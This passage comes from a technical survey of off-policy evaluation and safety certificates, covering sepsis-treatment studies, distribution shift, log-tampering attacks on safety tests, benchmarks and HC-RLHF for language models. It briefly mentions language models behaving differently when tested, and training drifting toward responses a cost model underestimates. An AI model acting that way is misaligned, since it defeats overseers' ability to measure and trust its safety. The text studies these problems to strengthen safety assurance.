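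Proxies are recorded signs of the hidden cause, such as a nurse's nausea score. Proxy methods can recover the policy's value if the proxies are rich enough to distinguish every relevant difference in the hidden cause. Kallus and Zhou observe that this condition amounts, in a sense, to having a proxy for every unobserved confounder. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add that nobody can verify the condition from data and that the resulting estimation problem is statistically hard.

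### The dispute over sepsis treatment

Sepsis has been the main test case, and the constrained sepsis policies described earlier depend on the same kind of records. Physicians give sicker patients more drugs, and sicker patients die more often. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined records of 19,275 patients. In one self-normalized estimate, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than both the learned policy and the physicians' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment had a nonzero weight under that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

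The records largely captured severity, but the analysis compressed 47 measurements into 750 groups, which can hide a recorded cause as much as not measuring it would. There was also little data for evaluating the learned policy, since only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight under it. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients.

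Gottesman and colleagues also criticized a popular informal check, which plots mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two doses matched, but policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment produced similar curves.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed the best-known system, the AI Clinician, from intensive-care records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce it in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and found that a zero-drug policy usually scored higher than the physicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the zero-drug estimate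 uses only the healthiest patients. They argued that if the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressors than physicians give.

That reply rules out one crude form of the bias, but a subtler hidden cause could still favor vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the physicians' policy, against an actual 22.5%. This match doesn't test for confounding, since a dosing model with event rates of 2% and 8% predicts the physician's own cost of 0.032 perfectly and still gets the target's cost wrong. They said that the system needed prospective testing before any clinical use.

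*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which weighted and model-based estimates of a sepsis treatment policy were optimistic, but the policy performed poorly when they ran it in a simulator. *Position* (2024), a critique based on more than 17,000 evaluation experiments with sepsis data, found that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

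The Bottom Line's *OVISS* appraises a study of when to start the drug vasopressin. The study used weighted importance sampling to compare a learned rule with one that imitated the clinicians. The learned rule scored higher, but the weights cannot adjust for anything the records omit. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true" and recommends treating most outputs of such models as hypotheses.

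A confounded log can still shorten the trial of a hypothesis. Bruns-Smith and Zhou simulated an algorithm that used worst-case bounds from a confounded log to rule out poor actions before it began learning by acting. Over 250 episodes, it lost less than half as much reward as an algorithm that started with no data. An algorithm that treated the log as unconfounded lost more than ten times as much as the one with no data.

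## When deployment differs from the log

A certificate applies only to the conditions of the logging period, even if the log is complete and a computer randomized every dose. Importance weights correct for a change of policy but not for a change of environment, because they leave the mix of patients and the effect of each dose as they were in the log.

### What can change

*Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) separates two kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in who arrives. With the event rates used earlier, the target policy's cost is 0.025 + 0.25f, where f is the share of patients who are frail. The cost is 0.05 when 10% of patients are frail, and it exceeds the limit of 0.06 when more than 14% are. Concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on the person and the action. If a more potent insulin raised the event rate after high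 doses from 8% to more than 10%, the policy would exceed the limit even with the same patients.

Either change can happen suddenly, as when a hospital opens a clinic in another city, or gradually. People may also react to the new policy itself. Nurses who come to trust the computer might check blood sugar less often, which would make both doses more dangerous. The old log has no record of such reactions because nobody had yet seen the new policy, so only a cautious, staged deployment would reveal them. Language models that may behave differently when tested pose a related problem, discussed in a later section.

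### The worst case near the logged environment

An operator who cannot say how conditions will change can choose a set of environments near the logged one and bound the cost in the worst of them. This is called distributionally robust evaluation. Write P for the distribution of episodes that the target policy would produce under the logged conditions, and Q for the distribution after a change. Two common sets are:

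- every Q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from P, the average of log(Q/P) over episodes from Q, is at most a radius ρ
- every Q under which no kind of episode is more than Λ times as common as under P

With the second set, the worst-case cost is the average cost of the worst 1/Λ share of episodes, which is the CVaR described earlier. With the first, it is

min over α > 0 of [α log E(e^(cost/α)) + αρ],

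where E is the average under P. The worst Q counts each episode in proportion to e^(cost/α), so costly episodes count for more. Blanchet and colleagues use the equivalent formula for rewards. It turns a search over all distributions into a search for one number, α, and the operator can estimate the average inside it by weighting the log.

The dosing policy reaches its limit when events become 1.2 times as common, rising from 5% of meals to 6%. That corresponds to Λ = 1.2, or a divergence of only about 0.001. These figures assume unlimited data. With 10,000 episodes, the t bound reaches the limit when events become only about 1.08 times as common.

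| Radius ρ | Worst-case cost, target policy | Worst-case cost, standard dose only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.159 |

A radius of 0.001 protects patients against only a slight change, but with a radius above about 0.027, even a policy that gives only standard doses cannot pass, however long the log is.

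### Choosing the radius

Blanchet and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from differences among past environments. They used records of 180,002 Michigan voters in 101 cities, from an experiment that randomly sent people either no letter or one of four letters urging them to vote. They randomly split the cities 100 times, each time measuring the divergence between a fifth of the cities and the rest. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. In the dosing example, a radius of 0.2 would allow an event after nearly a quarter of meals.

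The radius is large partly because the divergence measures every difference between cities, including differences in age or household size that may hardly affect the outcome.

They then tested policies on each city after training them on all the others. The reward was 1 for a vote, minus a cost of 0.30 to 0.38 that depended on the letter. In the worst 5% of cities, an ordinary policy scored −0.110 or less. Robust policies raised that figure to −0.101 at a radius of 0.1, −0.079 at 0.2 and −0.068 at 0.3. Their average score was comparable to the ordinary policy's. Cities had fewer than 1,800 voters on average, so some of the low scores probably reflect sampling noise rather than a real shift. In an example at a radius of 0.4, the policy sent almost no one a letter, because sending none had the least variable reward.

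Another suggestion is to treat robustness as insurance and choose the largest radius for which the loss in expected reward is acceptable. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure. An operator with a fixed cost limit can instead report the radius at which the certificate fails, much like reporting the Γ at which a hidden cause would overturn it.

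### Estimating the worst case

Plain importance weights can make the worst-case formula fail, as Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. The weights in a finite log rarely average exactly 1. If their average is below e^(−ρ), the expression falls without limit as α grows, and the computed worst-case cost is minus infinity. At ρ = 0.001, this would happen in about 45% of dosing logs with 10,000 episodes. Self-normalized weights avoid the problem.

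Kallus and colleagues also add a predictive model, which helps when nobody recorded the action probabilities. The model has to predict e^(cost/α), but the right α is unknown. So they roughly estimate α from part of the data, fit two models at that value, and then solve for α again.

They tested the method on a simulated problem with five actions and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Given enough data, it had a lower error than self-normalized weighting at every radius. With at least 10,000 records, it was competitive with methods given the true action probabilities, even when it used estimated ones. It could be less stable than weighting when the log was short, the probabilities were unknown and the radius was large. When they used a related method to train policies, the worst-case reward rose by about 1% at a radius of 0.1, and by less at larger radii. As the radius grows, every policy's worst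 case approaches the lowest possible reward, so the differences between policies shrink.

The confidence intervals from both papers are valid only in large samples. The operator does not need them for a yes-or-no cost. The worst-case cost rises with the event rate, so the operator can instead put any of the earlier upper bounds on that rate into the formula.

### Saying what may change

A policy can stay within its limit under a larger shift when the set of possible shifts is more specific. If the share of frail patients rises from 10% to 14%, the divergence is 0.008 and the dosing policy just reaches its limit. That divergence is eight times the most the policy can withstand under the general set, because the general set includes shifts in which events become more common without any change in the patients.

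*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere et al., 2022) applies this idea to Seldonian algorithms. Its fairness guarantees still hold after the proportions of different groups change, if the new proportions stay within limits the user sets and people within each group behave as before. The dosing operator could likewise reweight the log to the largest plausible share of frail patients. With 10,000 episodes and a t bound, the certificate would hold for any share up to about 11.7%.

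*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses one set for changes in who arrives and another for changes in how rewards respond. It measures distance by how far probability has to move from one outcome to another, so the user can decide which shifts count as severe. Unlike the two sets described earlier, such a set can also include outcomes that were impossible under the logged conditions.

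Data from the new environment can narrow the possibilities further. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (2026) combines a limited amount of this data with other knowledge about the change. But small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the hospital keeps its old policy at a new clinic, where events happen 1.2 times as often. Even if it knew the old rate exactly, it would need data from about 5,000 meals to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there were none.

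### Worst cases at every step

When episodes have several decisions, the standard approach is a robust Markov decision process. The introductory text *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a policy's worst-case return over a set of plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with a historical dataset. The calculation usually replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation with the worst average allowed for that state and action. *DR-SAC* (2025), for example, places a separate Kullback–Leibler set around the transition probabilities of each state and action.

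Treating each step separately makes the calculation easier, but it can combine changes that could never happen together. Suppose a patient has ten daytime and ten evening meals a week, and a new insulin acts either faster or slower than the old one. If it is faster, the target policy causes events at 8% of daytime meals and 2% of evening meals. If it is slower, the two rates are reversed. Either way, the patient averages 1.0 event a week, which is within the limit of 1.2. A step-by-step worst case assumes fast insulin by day and slow insulin in the evening, which gives 1.6 events, so the operator refuses to certify a policy that meets the limit in both cases. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) notes that uncertainty sets built this way can be overly conservative in problems with many dimensions for this reason.

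The size of the set also depends on whether the radius applies to each decision or to the whole episode, because divergence adds up over decisions. If the same shift applies at all 20 meals, a divergence of 0.001 per meal amounts to 0.02 for the week and raises the expected number of events from 1.0 to 1.2. A limit of 0.001 for the whole week would allow a rise to only about 1.04. An operator who estimates a radius from whole episodes but applies it to each decision will therefore allow for a much larger change than intended.

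The step-by-step bound is at least safe, because its set includes every fixed shift. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes less conservative methods that average over a bad portion of the set instead of taking its worst member. That average does not cover every environment in the set, so it cannot replace the worst case in a certificate.

### Forecasting a trend

If conditions drift steadily, the operator can forecast the new policy's cost. Suppose that cost rose linearly from 0.04 to 0.06 over the logging period. The average is 0.05 and the usual t bound on it is about 0.055, so an operator who relied on that bound would certify a policy that is about to exceed the limit.

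Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, present a method called SPIN that replaces the average with a forecast:

1. Use per-decision importance weights to estimate how the candidate policy would have performed in each past episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode of interest.
3. Create many artificial histories by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors, then refit the curve each time to get a confidence interval.
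4. Deploy the candidate only if the lower bound on its future reward is above the upper bound for the existing safe policy.

The operator sets aside separate data for the final test, as in other Seldonian methods.

Forecasting widens the margin even when the cost is not changing. At the end of the dosing log, a fitted straight line has twice the standard error of the average. With a constant cost of 0.05, the upper bound would be about 0.061 instead of 0.055, and the policy would narrowly fail.

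SPIN assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a known type and that past actions do not cause the drift. Sudden breaks and reactions to the policy both violate these assumptions. Chandak and colleagues first considered a more basic assumption, that transition probabilities and rewards change only slightly between episodes. But they prove that performance could then still change by up to

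γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ)

from one episode to the next, where ε_P and ε_R limit the changes in transitions and mean rewards, and R_max is the largest reward. At γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, a change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities could shift the total by 0.38.

SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests varied with the seasons. The table shows how often each method deployed a policy worse than the safe one, which was meant to happen at most 5% of the time.

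| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made the estimates noisier and the intervals wider, so this test approved fewer new policies. SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded the target at the two higher speeds of change. Its intervals are guaranteed only in the limit of an infinitely large log. SPIN also kept its failure rate near 5% in a diabetes simulation where patients' sensitivity to insulin varied over time, even though performance there did not always follow the type of curve SPIN assumes.

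### False records

A log can also record the past incorrectly because of faulty equipment, transcription errors or tampering. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) measured how many false episodes must be added to a log for a bad policy to pass a safety test. Their attacker knows the test and adds copies of an episode with the largest possible importance weight and the highest possible reward.

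Experiments on a small grid task and a diabetes simulator started with 1,500 genuine episodes and used Hoeffding's bound. In both cases the new policy was worse than the old one. Adding 49 false episodes was enough to certify the new policy with plain importance weights, and adding one was enough with self-normalized weights.

The figure of 49 follows from Hoeffding's formula. If b is the largest weighted reward, adding k false episodes to n genuine ones raises the average by about bk/(n + k), while the margin is b√(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))). At δ = 0.05 and n = 1,500, the increase exceeds the margin once k reaches 49, whatever the value of b. With 10,000 genuine episodes, it would take 124 false ones, a smaller share of the log. Self-normalized weights are more vulnerable to false episodes because one enormous weight can dominate the sum. In the weekly dosing log, a single invented week of 20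 high doses and no events would have a weight of about 91 million and would reduce the estimated cost almost to zero.

Adding records does less damage to a plain weighted estimate of cost when the weights are small, because an invented episode without an event contributes nothing. Changing existing records does more damage. In the harmful variant of the single-meal log, the target's true cost is 0.07, and about 240 of the 10,000 records show an event after a high dose. Relabeling 63 of those records as uneventful would bring the t bound below 0.06.

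Ozisik and Thomas propose a defense, Panacea, that caps the importance weights. The user specifies the largest number of false episodes the log might contain and the most those episodes may raise the lower bound on reward, and Panacea computes the cap. For 49 false episodes among about 1,500 and a permitted rise of 0.1, the cap on plain weights is about 3.1. With that cap, no number of false episodes they tried, up to about 150, got the bad policy through. With self-normalized weights and a permitted rise of 0.01, it took 65 false episodes instead of one to get the bad policy past the diabetes test, and no number they tried got it past the grid test.

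These results depend on giving Panacea the true number of false episodes, which an operator would have to guess. Tighter caps also make it reject more good policies. To certify a cost limit, the operator would have to apply Panacea to the mirrored cost, as with any method that caps the weights.

When each episode is a single meal, an operator can allow for altered records more simply by assuming that each one omits an event that followed a high dose, then recomputing the bound. The original dosing certificate, which is based on the t bound, would still hold with up to 17 such records in 10,000.

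## How accurate the estimates and intervals prove in tests

Researchers can check estimates in a simulator by generating a log with one policy, applying each method to it, and then running the target policy to find its true value. Operators cannot make this check for a policy that nobody has run.

### What a test has to measure

A full test of these methods would measure five things:

- **Error:** the distance between the estimate and the true value, usually squared and averaged over repeated logs.
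- **Ranking:** how well the estimates put several policies in order. Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Regret is the value lost by picking the policy with the best estimate.
- **Coverage:** the share of logs whose interval contains the true value.
- **Width:** the size of the interval, since an interval that spans every possible cost has perfect coverage and no use.
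- **False certificates:** how often the procedure certifies a policy that breaks the limit.

Measuring coverage takes many logs because each log gives only one yes-or-no result. With 200 logs, an estimate of a true coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. For the dosing log of 10,000 episodes, the t bound fails about 5.8% of the time instead of 5%, and detecting that difference would take about 3,000 logs, or 30 million simulated meals. Ten logs are too few to measure coverage well, since an interval with only 80% coverage would contain the true value in all ten about one time in nine.

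A test for false certificates also needs a policy barely over the limit. The harmful dosing variant is so far over it that simulating it would produce almost no false certificates even if the bound were slightly invalid.

The "true" cost of the dosing target is itself an estimate, measured over 10,000 runs. Its standard error is 0.0022, about two-thirds of the error of the weighted estimate under test.

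### The main benchmarks

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. They ran each condition ten times and measured only squared error. No estimator was consistently the most accurate. MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation was most often near the best, with an error within 10% of the lowest in 30% of conditions. The table summarizes their advice.

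| Condition | Methods that tended to do best |
|---|---|
| Short episodes, similar policies | Self-normalized per-decision weights |
| Long episodes, similar policies, a good measure of similarity between states | State-visit weights |
| Very different policies, or a random environment | Fitted Q evaluation |
| A model that cannot represent the true values | MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation |
| Badly estimated action probabilities | Simple methods without weights |

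Differences between the policies affected the error at least as much as episode length did. In one pair of tests, longer episodes raised the error about tenfold, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies raised it about a hundredfold. In Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no method based on a fitted model or value function clearly beat the plain average of the logged rewards.

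*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a set of tasks with simulated robots, mazes and a robotic hand. Each task has 10 to 96 policies to evaluate, and the scores are absolute error, regret and rank correlation. On tasks with varied data and policies trained on that same data, fitted Q evaluation and predictive models clearly beat methods based on weights. Rank correlation was 0.69 on those tasks but only 0.25 on a second group, where the logs covered the policies' behavior less well. In the second group, importance weighting ranked policies better than fitted Q evaluation, although fitted Q evaluation had the lowest error.

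These results provide little evidence about logs with stored action probabilities, because Fu and colleagues withheld the probabilities and the weighting methods that need them had to estimate them. On tasks where one version of fitted Q evaluation did badly, it greatly overestimated the value of poor policies, which is the most dangerous kind of error for an operator choosing what to deploy.

Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the usual scores can hide this danger. In their example, one estimator undervalues good policies and another overvalues bad ones, yet both have the same squared error, rank correlation and regret. If the operator then tries out the top few policies on real users, only the second estimator exposes those users to bad policies. Their alternative score takes the k policies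 an estimator ranks highest and computes

(value of the best of them − value of the old policy) / standard deviation of their values.

They tested five estimators on seven control tasks, with ten runs each. With k = 5, the best estimator by the new score differed from the best by squared error in 42 of the 70 runs. But the new score measures the spread of rewards, not whether any chosen policy breaks a cost limit. *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) describes the software behind these tests. The software can also report a safety violation rate and the two kinds of testing error. It includes Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, t and bootstrap bounds, so a researcher could use it to count false certificates.

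### Whether any ranking is stable

Even the same algorithm can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. BestDICE, which estimates state-visit ratios by solving for a saddle point, was among the three worst of eight methods on every DOPE score in the tasks with good data. On mountain car, it had the lowest squared error of the five estimators that Kiyohara and colleagues tested, but it was also the worst at keeping bad policies off the shortlist when the operator tried out more than three policies.

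Doubly robust estimates have a similarly mixed record. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, found them the most stable of six estimators for single decisions, such as which customers get an offer when the budget covers only some. In the tests by Voloshin and colleagues, they often did worse than simpler methods when episodes were long or the environment was random. The results are compatible because Li's weights could not exceed 50, while weights in long episodes are multiplied across steps and can grow much larger.

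Using estimated action probabilities harmed the results most in Li's tests. Plain weighting failed in 6.3% of settings with exact probabilities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, while doubly robust estimates hardly changed. The advantage of estimated over true probabilities described earlier did not appear because Li estimated the probabilities and the costs from different records.

### How often the intervals hold

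These benchmarks mainly report error and ranking, and newer work often does the same. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), for example, scores its method by error, rank correlation and regret over five runs. These measures cannot show whether an interval is valid.

The bootstrap tests by Wang and colleagues measure coverage and show how much of the difficulty comes from using episodes collected under a different policy. On the cliff task, with 50 episodes from the target policy itself, intervals from simulated episodes covered the true value 94% of the time and had an average width of 10. With episodes from a different policy, coverage was 72% and the average width was 687, as noted earlier.

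A more accurate estimator does not necessarily give a more reliable interval. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) found that the coverage of bootstrap intervals closely followed the accuracy of the estimate at their center, but when the action probabilities had to be estimated, the coverage of intervals around the paper's new estimator fell faster than the estimator's accuracy. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build intervals from real and synthetic data together. Coverage tests are especially important for these intervals because synthetic data can reproduce a model's errors.

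*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) comes closest to measuring false certificates. It examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from intensive-care records. The records contain too little data on many treatments, so the simulator uses assumed effects for them. By default, a rarely used treatment acts like the average of the common ones, but an alternative setting makes it fatal. A policy that treats patients at random has a survival rate of 78% under the default and 1% under the alternative. A method can therefore look accurate on this benchmark because of a rule that no patient data support.

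Alif and colleagues certify one policy as better than another only if the first policy's value under the fatal rule exceeds the second's value under the averaging rule. They assume that the second policy's rare treatments have no hidden benefit. They checked the certificates in another sepsis simulator, whose true dynamics they knew.

| Effects of common treatments | Pairs of policies certified | Certificates that were wrong |
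|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 69% | 0% |
| Estimated from simulated patients | 69% | 10.6% |
| Estimated, with bootstrap intervals | 50% | 2.4% |
| Estimated, with bounds valid at every sample size | 0% | None issued |

Most of the wrong certificates compared two policies that used only common treatments, so ordinary estimation error caused them, not the invented effects. The valid bounds always contained the true value, but they spanned 94% of the possible range, even with 2,000 to 10,000 patients. Omitting patients' diabetes status from the records raised the share of wrong certificates from 7.5% to 43.7%.

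These percentages are shares of the certificates issued, so they are not directly comparable to δ. They also concern which of two policies has better survival, not whether a policy meets a cost limit.

### Why reward benchmarks may mislead about rare costs

None of these benchmarks measures how often an upper bound on cost holds. Studies of cost limits more often run the finished policy in a simulator and report its cost, as the fifteen-task curation study did. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) calls off-policy evaluation "highly unstable" and presents a practical training algorithm designed to avoid it. The insulin experiment is one of the few tests that counted how often a procedure with a stated error probability made harmful decisions, and it had only 200 trials per setting.

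Good results on rewards may not carry over to rare costs, partly because rewards in the benchmarks are unusually predictable. In seven of the eight environments used by Voloshin and colleagues, the state and action fully determined the reward. A good model can then remove much of the noise from an estimate, but in the dosing example even a perfect model removes little.

Scaling can also hide errors. An error of 0.01 in the estimated event rate is a fifth of the dosing target's event rate of 0.05, but only about 1% of the 0.95 probability that a meal passes without an event. The estimate would therefore look excellent on a benchmark that scored this probability as a reward. Li designed six of the simulated problems to keep average outcomes well above zero, because relative errors become misleading near zero. This makes comparisons between estimators fairer but leaves out rare costs.

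An estimate or bound that is too low is cautious for a reward but dangerous for a cost. Importance weighting on long episodes and the t bound on skewed data can therefore look safer in reward tests than they are for costs.

Extreme values also make estimates less accurate. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* includes a test in which the rewards have infinite variance. Over 400 trials, a standard neural-network estimate often missed the true mean by more than 0.2, while a method that modeled the whole distribution never did. Those rewards were symmetric, so the estimates could be too high or too low. When the extreme values are rare, very large costs, most logs contain too few of them, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

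### Choosing an estimator without knowing the answer

No estimator performs best in every test, so the operator has to choose one and its settings. Voloshin and colleagues point out that off-policy evaluation lacks a proper validation signal for this choice. Even benchmark researchers sometimes use information that an operator would not have. For example, Fu and colleagues tuned one of their methods using the true values of policies on one task, then kept those settings for the others.

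Choosing the estimate with the smallest standard error can be a serious mistake. In the lingering-insulin example, state-visit weighting that ignores the previous dose gives about 1.0 event a week with a standard error of 0.014. Per-decision weighting averages the correct value, 1.27, but with a standard error of about 0.55. An operator who prefers the smaller standard error will certify a policy that breaks the limit of 1.2.

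Testing each estimator on the old policy, whose cost is known, doesn't help much because every importance weight is exactly 1, so all the weighting methods give the logged average.

Li tested whether the effective sample size can be used to detect unreliable estimates. When one log gave a bad estimate and another gave a good one, it correctly identified the bad one about 85% of the time. It was much less useful for comparing candidate policies on a single log, which is what an operator usually needs. When a poor model supplied the action probabilities, its accuracy fell as low as 5%, meaning it nearly always flagged the good estimate instead of the bad one.

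Kuzborskij and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on reward instead of the highest estimate, which avoids favoring a policy whose estimate is high only because it is uncertain. Choosing among methods by their bounds is unsafe, because the most favorable bound may come from a method whose assumptions are false. Even if all the methods are valid, reporting the lowest of several upper bounds on cost can raise the error probability, just as testing several policies can. The operator should choose the method and its settings before looking at the test data, or divide δ among the methods.

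### Comparisons with live results

Estimates can be tested without a simulator if a company runs two policies side by side on randomly assigned users. A researcher can then predict the second policy's result from the first one's log and compare the prediction with the actual result. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, partly because they are expensive. Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2021), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, note that live tests of recommendation systems take time and money and risk failure, and they offer real recommendation logs for research on off-policy evaluation.

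Data from past randomized trials are a cheaper substitute. Li took two marketing experiments that assigned promotions at random and discarded records to imitate a log from a more selective policy. The full trial data then provided a reference value for the policy under test. This value is noisy, so Li reports these results separately from those from tests with known exact answers.

The short-video experiment described earlier also used real users, but its intervals were for individual outcomes, so it did not test a bound on the average. In medicine, the AI Clinician's mortality predictions closely matched actual mortality under the physicians' existing policy, but this did not test predictions for a new policy.

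One live comparison cannot validate a method. Suppose a hospital ran the target dosing policy for 10,000 meals and compared the result with an estimate from 10,000 logged meals. Chance alone could produce a difference of almost 0.008. If the log recorded the high dose's probability as 25% instead of 20%, the hospital would miss the mistake about half the time. Measuring coverage requires many such comparisons. If the bound held in all of 20 independent deployments, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence only that it holds at least 86% of the time.

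## What such certificates can contribute to AI safety assurance

A company with a new AI model to release is in much the same position as the hospital with its dosing rule. It has records of an older model's behavior, and a live trial could harm real people. A certificate would commit the company to a definition of the harm, a limit on it and a probability of error. An outside auditor could check the premises and recompute the bound. With too little data, the result would be "no solution found", so the company could not get a certificate by testing less. Ordinary testing does reward testing less, because a developer who looks less hard will find fewer problems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers present an AI system as safe because they cannot find problems with it.

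### One part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for advanced AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. It is less clear how much evidence a developer must supply. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software match the required rigor to the level of risk, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found no such standard for frontier AI.

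A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "deploying this agent poses no unacceptable risk", into narrower ones. A certificate could support one of these, for instance that the agent deletes files without permission in at most one session in 1,000. Each of the certificate's eight premises would then need its own evidence.

Doubts add up quickly in such an argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. By the same arithmetic, an auditor who is 99% sure of each of the eight premises, with independent doubts, is only 92% sure that all of them hold. A certificate's claim includes a probability, like "the chance of harm above this size is at most 1%". Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can defend such a claim more confidently than one without a probability.

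Feakins and colleagues would still object to a safety case that rested mainly on certificates. In their view, aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and the final tests are only one step. A certificate tests a finished system, so it cannot replace evidence about how the developer built it. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms researchers' judgment and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Fixing the limit before the test gives some protection against this harm, because nobody can argue afterwards that a failing result should count as a pass.

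### Training a language model under a cost limit

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applies the Seldonian framework to language models:

1. People compare pairs of responses and judge separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. The developer trains a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. The cost model scores each response, and the difference between two scores predicts which one people would call more harmful.
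2. The developer trains the language model on part of the prompts. Training maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a deliberately inflated margin, below a limit.
3. The new model answers the held-out prompts, and the developer keeps it only if a t upper bound on its average cost is within the limit.

The new model generates its own answers in the third step, so the method is not off-policy and the developer needs no importance weights. The developer can allow this because a bad answer does no harm if it goes only to a cost model.

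The experiments used three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a cost limit but no margin or final test. With cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, both methods produced models within the limit. At −9 and −12 only HC-RLHF did, though each result comes from a single run. An OpenAI model also judged responses to 100 new prompts from two versions of a Llama model, one trained with each method. For harmlessness, it preferred the HC-RLHF version 46 times and the Safe RLHF version 29 times, with the rest tied. For helpfulness, it preferred the HC-RLHF version 55 times and the Safe RLHF version 30 times.

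To check the guarantee, the researchers ran 30 trials on the smallest model with δ = 0.1, which permits a 10% failure rate. No trial produced a model over the limit, but 30 trials are only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

### Whether the score measures the harm

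With 4,000 held-out prompts, the margin in the final test is only about 2% of the scores' standard deviation, so an unlucky sample of prompts is a minor concern. The certificate's value depends mostly on whether the recorded cost captures the harm, and here a learned model produces that cost.

Comparisons between responses determine only the differences between their scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any of the cost model's predictions, so a limit of 0 or −9 has no meaning on its own. Safe RLHF helps to fix the scale by adding training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. Its users therefore can't state the limit in units they understand, which was one advantage of using a cost limit.

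An average can also hide a serious failure. If 99 responses score −5 and one scores 20, the average is −4.75, which is within a limit of −4 even if the response that scored 20 explains how to make a poison.

Training can make the score less reliable. The HC-RLHF paper notes that when a language model is trained against a learned reward, the score can keep rising while the quality of the responses falls. A language model trained against a learned cost can likewise drift toward responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Testing on new prompts will not expose this drift, because the same cost model scores the responses in both training and testing.

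A developer could instead ask people to label a random sample of the new model's responses as harmful or harmless, and certify that the share of harmful responses is below a limit. That limit would be easy to understand, but the certificate would depend on the accuracy of the labelers, who may miss nearly all harms of some kinds, such as subtle security flaws in long programs.

### Old logs and long outputs

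Language models satisfy some of the assumptions of off-policy evaluation unusually well. A model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from probabilities that software can store exactly. But the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the importance weight is also a product.

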